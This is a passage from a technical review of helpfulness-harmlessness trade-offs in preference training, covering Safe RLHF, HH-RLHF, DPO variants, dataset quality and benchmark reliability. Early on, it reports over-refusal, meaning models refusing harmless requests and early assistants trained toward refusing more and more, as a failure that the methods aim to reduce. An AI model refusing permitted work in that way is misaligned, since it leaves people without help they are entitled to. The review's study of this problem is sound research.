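Ambiguous requests are a more practical problem. Suppose 100 people ask, in the same words, which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Perhaps 98 want to avoid an accident and two want to hurt someone. The model can't tell them apart, so it can't refuse only the two. It can ask about the purpose, though the two may lie, or it can warn against the mixtures without explaining how to produce more gas. Training on better data can make the model respond in these ways, but it still won't know what each person intends.

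*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points to research that traces many safety failures to models overgeneralizing from words or meanings. A model can avoid these mistakes, such as refusing to explain how to terminate a contract, without helping anyone do harm. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) likewise argues that improving harmlessness need not reduce helpfulness.

In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how much of the conflict comes from a dataset. They train a reward model on all the data, then train it further on one aim and record any drop in accuracy on the others. Their score is the average of the squared drops. With two aims, if extra training on helpful pairs lowers accuracy on harmless pairs by 6 points, and extra training on harmless pairs lowers accuracy on helpful pairs by 2, the score is $(6^2 + 2^2)/2 = 20$.

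"Hummer: Towards Limited Competitive Preference Dataset" also introduces a dataset with less conflict between objectives, built by having GPT-4 sort preference pairs under accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Harmlessness is not on the list, so low conflict in this dataset can't show that helpfulness and harmlessness are easy to combine.

### Safe RLHF and separate labels

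*Safe RLHF* addresses the problem by collecting separate rankings of the same replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Before ranking, workers check each reply against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it raises no concern in any of them. HH-RLHF has neither the safety labels nor a second ranking of the same replies.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a *cost model*, $C$, which learns to give harmful replies a score above zero and safe replies a score below zero. A variant of PPO then looks for the language model that solves

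$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the safety limit is. In practice, training maximizes $R - \lambda C$ and keeps adjusting $\lambda$. If the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. Once the model is comfortably within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness. This removes much of the incentive to refuse more and more, which was the problem with Anthropic's early assistants.

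After three rounds of this training, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness both improved, but that alone doesn't refute the trade-off, because Alpaca-7B was weak enough to have plenty of room to improve in both. A trade-off only has to appear once a model is so good that it can't gain more of one without losing some of the other. A second experiment, which replaced the adjustable $\lambda$ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, is more informative. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the other's expense, and moderate weights improved both by less than the adjustable $\lambda$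 did. The balance between the aims therefore mattered even with separate labels, and *Safe RLHF* still describes the aims as inherently conflicting.

The audit suggests that the data were also better, in that a smaller share of the harmless replies were unhelpful. Chehbouni and colleagues examined BeaverTails, a dataset from the same research effort. About 45% of its preferred replies were harmful, much as in HH-RLHF, but their classifier labeled only 19% of the harmless ones as unhelpful, compared with 79% in the hand-labeled sample of HH-RLHF. The comparison is rough because the classifier was trained on HH-RLHF and was about 79% accurate on unhelpful replies.

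### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later methods keep the two separate scores but enforce the limit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee, absent from *Safe RLHF*, that the trained model is likely to meet the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training.

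A limit on the average cost can also be met when one reply is very harmful. For example, nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero. RAD, a 2026 method, therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, avoid training on both aims together. Using separate labels from the *Safe RLHF* project, they train four models with DPO to be more helpful, less helpful, more harmless and less harmless. Subtracting the parameters of the less helpful model from those of the more helpful one gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and they make one for harmlessness in the same way. A developer can then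 add any amount of each to a model without further training. These are GPT-4o's scores for the method and for *Safe RLHF*:

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | *Safe RLHF* | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference vectors | 5.64 | 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Safe RLHF* | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | *Safe RLHF* | 3.40 | 8.47 |
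| Mistral-7B | Preference vectors | 4.97 | 7.36 |

With Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, preference vectors do better on both measures, so a researcher who tested only that model could conclude that the method avoids the trade-off. The other two models become more helpful but less harmless, and the trade-off is large for Mistral-7B. Separate labels make it possible to adjust the balance, but they don't ensure that a model can improve on both measures.

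Other recent methods change what counts as a good response to a risky request. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards any help the model can safely give, including a safer alternative. The paper reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer on dual-use requests and much more helpful than the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, but the paper also reports gains in controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards an explanation and a constructive alternative, much like the "hostage negotiator" behaviour that HH-RLHF had too few examples to teach.

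## Whether results carry over to newer preference data

If part of the helpfulness-harmlessness trade-off came from the way Anthropic collected its data, the same could be true of other findings, including which training method works best. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and the preference data that developers use now looks quite different. Whether a method that outperforms others on HH-RLHF also does so on newer data is a separate question from whether training on HH-RLHF still produces a good model, because a dataset could be poor for training and still be useful for comparing methods.

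### How the data have changed

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, sort general-purpose preference datasets into three generations. They put HH-RLHF in the first, along with Open Assistant, which volunteers built in 2023. They criticize these early datasets for simple prompts, replies from relatively weak models and few checks on the labelers.

In the second generation, from late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar replaced human annotators with GPT-4. HelpSteer kept human annotators but required them to pass a training course and reviewed their work. In the third generation, from late 2024, HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five independent judgments per pair and dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, while Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference combined selected parts of existing datasets.

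Wang, Zeng and colleagues work at the chip maker NVIDIA and were releasing a dataset of their own, so they had some interest in making the older ones look bad. But the differences are large enough to see without their ratings. The reply lengths for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback come from Dong and colleagues, who measured both with the same tokenizer:

| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3-Preference |
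|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2022 | October 2023 | March 2025 |
| Source of replies | Anthropic's in-house models | Four different models per prompt | 17 models from several developers |
| Source of labels | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Three to five people per pair, with specialists for science, code and languages |
| Tasks | Everyday requests and red-teaming | About half factual questions, plus mathematics, code, reasoning and creative writing | 46% general, 22% code, 20% in languages other than English, 12% science and technology |
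| Average reply | 82 tokens chosen, 74 rejected | 280 tokens chosen, 211 rejected | 1,695 characters, or very roughly 400 tokens |

Reply length distorts DPO's margin more on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF. The average length gap between chosen and rejected replies is about 9 tokens in HH-RLHF and 68 in UltraFeedback. With β = 0.1, raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 would add 0.04 to the average scaled margin on HH-RLHF and 0.34 on UltraFeedback. A group that tested SamPO, which is meant to correct this distortion, only on HH-RLHF could therefore easily underrate it.

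Newer labels aren't necessarily clean. GPT-4, which annotated UltraFeedback, gets 86% of the pairs in RewardBench right and tends to favour replies that resemble its own. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored every pair in five newer datasets with a reward model from Dong and colleagues' project. In four of the five, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. An earlier study found about the same agreement for HH-RLHF, where an ensemble of reward models fitted 75% of the training labels. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since that ensemble had trained on the labels it was checking. Still, they give reason to doubt that noise is peculiar to HH-RLHF.

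HelpSteer3-Preference also has no counterpart to the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, because Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and replies. A new method's harmlessness results on HH-RLHF therefore can't carry over to HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Does HH-RLHF still produce good models?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) provides the most direct test. Ivison, Wang and colleagues started with TÜLU 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 already trained with SFT on a broad mixture of instructions. They used DPO to train a separate model on each of 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately, and evaluated every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The average score was 56.8 before DPO, 58.1 for the model trained on HH-RLHF, and 61.0 for the model trained on the better version of UltraFeedback.

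| Category | SFT model | After HH-RLHF | After UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.6 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 45.4 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 58.1 | 61.0 |

HH-RLHF did better on this measure than its reputation suggests. It ranked fourth of the 14 datasets, behind Nectar and the two versions of UltraFeedback, and narrowly first among those with human labels. But nearly all of the benefit was in truthfulness, which was measured by a single benchmark of common misconceptions. Truthfulness rose by 9 points, while the other five categories fell by 0.3 points on average. UltraFeedback's largest gain was also in truthfulness, but it raised instruction following by 8.6 points and reasoning by 3.1.

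HH-RLHF also needed 158,530 pairs to reach almost the same average that HelpSteer reached with 9,270, which was 58.0. Ivison and colleagues attribute much of the difference between datasets to how annotators judge replies. In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, annotators score qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately. For UltraFeedback, averaging those scores instead of using GPT-4's overall score for the same replies improved the result by 0.7 points. HH-RLHF users can't do this because each pair has only one label.

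How much HH-RLHF helps probably depends on the starting model. TÜLU 2 could already hold a conversation, whereas Pythia-2.8B has to learn how from the chosen replies, so the dataset may well do more for a base model. A model that already writes better answers than Anthropic's models did in 2022 can still learn which of two poor answers is worse, but it gains little from becoming more likely to write the better one.

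By late 2025, HH-RLHF had dropped out of at least one comparison of this type. Djuhera and colleagues chose five datasets for how often they appear in research papers and on lists of open datasets, and HH-RLHF wasn't among them. They trained two models with DPO under fixed settings, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B after the same SFT, and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
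|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |

ORPO here is a data mixture that shares its name with a training method. UltraFeedback, which ranked first in 2024, came third for both models, and TuluDPO improved Llama about three times as much as UltraFeedback did. Djuhera and colleagues then used their annotations to pick pairs from all five datasets, and the resulting mixture outperformed TuluDPO with 30% fewer pairs. So a paper that replaces HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback uses newer data, but no longer the best openly available data.

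HH-RLHF's absence from the list concerns its use as training material. Researchers who want a well-known setup for comparing methods care instead about how the methods rank.

### PPO and DPO on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether the ranking of methods depends on the data. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs so that differences in size couldn't explain the results, though the Chatbot Arena dataset has only 20,465. Each PPO run used a reward model trained on the same pairs as the corresponding DPO run.

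| Training data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO did better in every comparison, but its lead on HH-RLHF is too small to be meaningful. A researcher who tested only on HH-RLHF would have called the two methods equal, whereas testing only on UltraFeedback would have led them to recommend PPO.

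Such a small gap is a serious drawback in a dataset meant for telling methods apart, because detecting a gap depends on its size relative to the noise. If the noise is the same on both datasets, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about $(1.2/0.1)^2 = 144$ times as many independent results as detecting a gap of 1.2. No academic group will run that many experiments. Finding no difference on HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence of no difference elsewhere, and researchers could abandon a useful method without realizing their mistake.

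The category scores suggest why the gap nearly vanished. PPO's advantage in reasoning and coding was about the same on both datasets:

| PPO's score minus DPO's | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Reasoning | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Coding | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Truthfulness | −2.0 | +2.2 |
| Safety | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Following instructions | +0.4 | +1.6 |

On HH-RLHF, PPO's losses in truthfulness and safety cancelled its gains in other categories, so the average hid differences between the methods. Truthfulness alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the two datasets. Reporting each category separately would show some of what the average hid, though category scores are noisier.

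Results on the same data can also depend on the test. When Xu, Fu and colleagues used a reward model to score replies to HH-RLHF's own test prompts, PPO clearly beat DPO. Ivison and colleagues measured coding, arithmetic and other skills that HH-RLHF barely covers. Perhaps PPO learns the preferences in HH-RLHF better than DPO does, but those preferences don't help much on the 11 benchmarks. If so, HH-RLHF would be a reasonable dataset for studying how well a method fits preferences, but a poor one for predicting which method produces the better assistant.

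### How far a lead extends beyond the training task

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) illustrates how narrow a method's advantage can be. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K, then tested them on other GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy across five methods ranged from 38.7% for SimPO to 58.0% for a version of GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method that compares each new reply with the average of a group), a gap of 19.3 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same five models were within 0.54 points of each other. On three tests of general reasoning and common sense, the trained models were within 0.47 points of each other.

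In an HH-RLHF experiment, the win rate on held-out HH-RLHF prompts corresponds to the GSM8K score. If chat results carry over as poorly as GSM8K results did, a lead of 5 or 10 points on those prompts could shrink to almost nothing on other tasks. Chat results may carry over better, because a habit such as answering more fully could help with nearly any question, while much of the variation on GSM8K came from whether models put their answers in the required format.

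Li's main experiment tested DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five training runs each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. One of the 19 was β-DPO, whose original paper reported a gain of more than 5 points on HH-RLHF.

Because Li made 19 comparisons, a variant had to reach a significance level of $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$ rather than the usual 0.05. ORPO, which adds preference training to the SFT loss, beat DPO by 4.1 points and still missed the threshold. The experiment therefore can't rule out that several variants are 2 or 3 points better than DPO. It does show that single-run gains of that size, which are common in HH-RLHF papers, are weak evidence.

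The ranking also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last to first, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. On a test of 1,319 problems, SimPO's lead over DPO could be chance, but its lead over SFT is too large to be. Most HH-RLHF experiments use small models, and rejecting SimPO after testing it on a small model would have been a mistake.

### Equal tuning on UltraFeedback

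Some published gaps between methods come from unequal tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave DPO and seven related methods the same SFT stage and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They used UltraFeedback and the Reddit summaries used in the DPO paper, not HH-RLHF.

On summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the eighth, ASFT, had 87.2%. Tuning made far more difference than the choice of loss. Adding a β parameter to ASFT, which originally has none, raised its win rate by 43.4 points. If Gorbatovski and colleagues had tested ASFT as published, they would have found a very large gap between it and the other methods, nearly all of it due to the missing β.

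The differences between methods were also unclear with the 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, but they were clear with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Four methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% with the Llama model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the other four scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. The better four, which include DPO and SimPO, use *pairwise* losses, which depend only on the difference between the chosen and rejected replies' scores. The weaker four use *pointwise* losses, which separately raise the chosen reply's score and lower the rejected reply's score.

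If training changes a pair's scores from 5 and 3 to 4 and 2, a pairwise loss stays the same, but a pointwise loss changes because it also depends on the overall level of the scores. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so a perfect separation in the predicted direction would have a 1/70 chance (about 1.4%) of occurring at random. The same separation appeared with Mistral-7B.

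Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on shifting overall levels. This would make a difference only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and performs poorly with either kind of loss on very hard ones. This is still a hypothesis, although their additional experiments support it. If it is right, the usual HH-RLHF experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model may fall outside the range in which the two kinds of loss perform measurably differently.

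Even when UltraFeedback is the fixed training set, preference-optimization methods have no single ranking that HH-RLHF results could carry over to. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reran DPO variants on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. SLiC-HF, a method that predates DPO, was among the more competitive on two difficult reasoning benchmarks, but it was near the bottom on AlpacaEval 2 in LSC-DPO's experiments. The survey also found that some methods suit base models and others suit instruction-tuned ones.

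### Seventeen algorithms and two older tasks

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a matched comparison that includes both HH-RLHF and summarization data. The paper describes a benchmark of 17 algorithms, although its results table lists 18. The team gave each algorithm the same computing budget, for a total of over 3,500 training runs. Both datasets are old, so the results are not direct evidence about newer data, but they show how much a ranking can change between two tasks when one team does all the tuning.

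The models had 2 billion parameters. These are win rates against the SFT model for some of the algorithms, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter reward model:

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
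| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

IPO is a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. It tied with DPO on summaries but fell 18 points behind on HH-RLHF. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. A poor choice of settings might explain it, because Spangher and colleagues picked the best runs using both reward and ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text and suits summaries much better than conversation.

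The correlation between the two columns is about 0.76 over all 18 algorithms, but much of that comes from methods that do badly in both, such as deep Q-networks. Among the 12 that won at least 55% of comparisons on summaries, the correlation is only about 0.3. Researchers can probably use HH-RLHF to tell a broken method from a working one, but it is less reliable for ranking the methods that work, which is what most papers use it for.

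Spangher and colleagues' version of DPO collects new preferences during training, rather than learning from Anthropic's fixed pairs as is usual. That may have helped it do so well on both tasks.

### β-DPO and ε-DPO trade places

Two attempts to improve on DPO's fixed β allow a more direct comparison between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. β-DPO, which grew out of experiments on HH-RLHF, sets β for a whole batch. ε-DPO, from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, sets it for each pair. It estimates whether moving the trained model slightly further from the reference model, or slightly closer, would separate the chosen reply from the rejected one more clearly. It lowers β a little for that pair if moving further would help, raises β if moving closer would, and otherwise leaves β unchanged. The estimate reuses numbers that DPO already computes, so it adds almost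 no computation.

The ε-DPO experiments use UltraFeedback for the main results, with chat models and general benchmarks, and HH-RLHF to examine the method's behavior more closely, with the small Gemma-2-2B. This division has become common. *LSC-DPO* (October 2026) follows it too, but uses 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for both parts and includes β-DPO and ε-DPO as baselines.

On UltraFeedback, ε-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than β-DPO, at 19.6% versus 16.6% with Llama and 19.4% versus 16.4% with Qwen. On the helpful-base subset of HH-RLHF, ε-DPO had the lower win rate. The error bars in the HH-RLHF experiment reflect only the choice of prompts, not differences between training runs, so the reversal is suggestive. The two methods are close competitors, of the kind that researchers use HH-RLHF to rank.

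β-DPO's results against ordinary DPO are more worrying. On HH-RLHF, Wu, Xie and colleagues had found it 5.6 points ahead with Pythia-2.8B. On UltraFeedback it was *behind* DPO, by 2.6 points with Llama and 0.8 with Qwen. Here too, the model and the test changed along with the data.

One likely contributor is β itself. The HH-RLHF runs in *LSC-DPO* start at the customary 0.1, but the UltraFeedback runs start at 0.01. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama trained on UltraFeedback, with different starting values:

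| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 10.8% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

The SFT model scored 6.8%, so a group that took β = 0.1 from the HH-RLHF literature would have lost most of DPO's benefit. It would also have found β-DPO about 2 points better than DPO, when at β = 0.01 it is 2.6 points worse, and measured LSC-DPO's lead over DPO as more than 10 points instead of 3.5. The best β may be lower because the replies are longer. Small changes per token add up to a larger margin over 280 tokens than over 80, so the loss flattens out sooner at the same β.

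This helps explain why results fail to carry over, and suggests that the failure is partly avoidable. Methods that adjust β will look good wherever the starting value is bad. Researchers need to tune DPO separately on each dataset before concluding that a new method works on one but not the other.

### A retest on Arena-Hard

Moving to UltraFeedback and its usual benchmarks doesn't guarantee stable conclusions either. The team behind LSC-DPO considered using Arena-Hard, but OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 that served as its judge in earlier work. They therefore took models that the inventors of SimPO had released, all trained from Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4.1 judge them. Every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model:

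| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| KTO | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Taken at face value, these results mean that preference training on UltraFeedback made these models worse, although the same methods score higher than SFT on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions. The ranking of SimPO and DPO also reverses between the two versions of Arena-Hard, though the difference on the second is within the margin of error.

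The SFT score in particular may be wrong. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3.1 8B model with similar SFT scored 2.6% on Arena-Hard, and DPO raised that to 19.0%. The retest's DPO score of 16.3% is close to theirs, but its SFT score of 26.4% is ten times as high. The judge may be strongly biased toward something the SFT model does, or someone may have evaluated the wrong model. Either way, *LSC-DPO* leaves Arena-Hard out of its main results, and comparisons between new scores and those published before the judge's retirement would be unreliable.

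Win rates on HH-RLHF also depend on a judge that a company can withdraw. But the human labels remain available, so anyone can still measure how well a model ranks the original pairs.

### Results that hold on both datasets

Some findings carry over. The size of PPO's lead over DPO varied twelvefold across the five datasets in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, but PPO led on all five. If the two methods were equal, that would happen about 3% of the time. The comparison on HH-RLHF got the direction right but lacked the statistical power to establish it.

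LSC-DPO is the clearest case of a new method that gains on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. It watches how far the model has already separated the pairs in a batch and changes β to keep training from stalling. After each update, it sets

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\, e^{-\eta\,(\beta m - z^*)}$$

where $m$ is the average margin in the batch, $\beta m$ is the scaled margin, $z^*$ is the target for it, and $\eta$ sets how quickly β responds. Say β is 0.01, the average margin is 60, the target is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The scaled margin of 0.6 is too high, so β falls to 0.0098. A lower β brings the scaled margin back down, to where the DPO loss is steeper and the pairs still have some influence on the model.

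On UltraFeedback, LSC-DPO beat DPO by 3.5 points with Llama and 4.9 with Qwen. On HH-RLHF, it had the highest win rate of the four methods tested, with both models and on both subsets. Its win rate against the chosen replies was about 79% on harmless-base and 82% to 87% on helpful-base. A gain that appears on two datasets, with two model families and in two kinds of test, is much better evidence than any single HH-RLHF result. The comparison still favours LSC-DPO somewhat, because its developers tuned its settings but ran β-DPO and ε-DPO on HH-RLHF with the values recommended in the original papers.

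The target $z^*$ seems to have carried over too. The developers found that values from 0.35 to 0.45 worked well on a separate portion of HH-RLHF, and they used 0.4 on UltraFeedback, where the best starting β was a tenth of its value on HH-RLHF. The scaled margin combines β with the margins the data produce, so its target may depend less on reply length than β does.

Running both datasets no longer takes much more compute than running one. On four H200 chips, each LSC-DPO run took under two hours on UltraFeedback and under one hour on a subset of HH-RLHF. But none of these studies compares a large set of DPO variants on both datasets while tuning each method separately. Such a comparison would take 384 runs with eight methods, two datasets and the 24 combinations of β and learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues used as a minimum. At eight chip-hours per UltraFeedback run and four per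 HH-RLHF run, those runs would take about 2,300 chip-hours before any repeats, which is a lot for a university group but little for a company.
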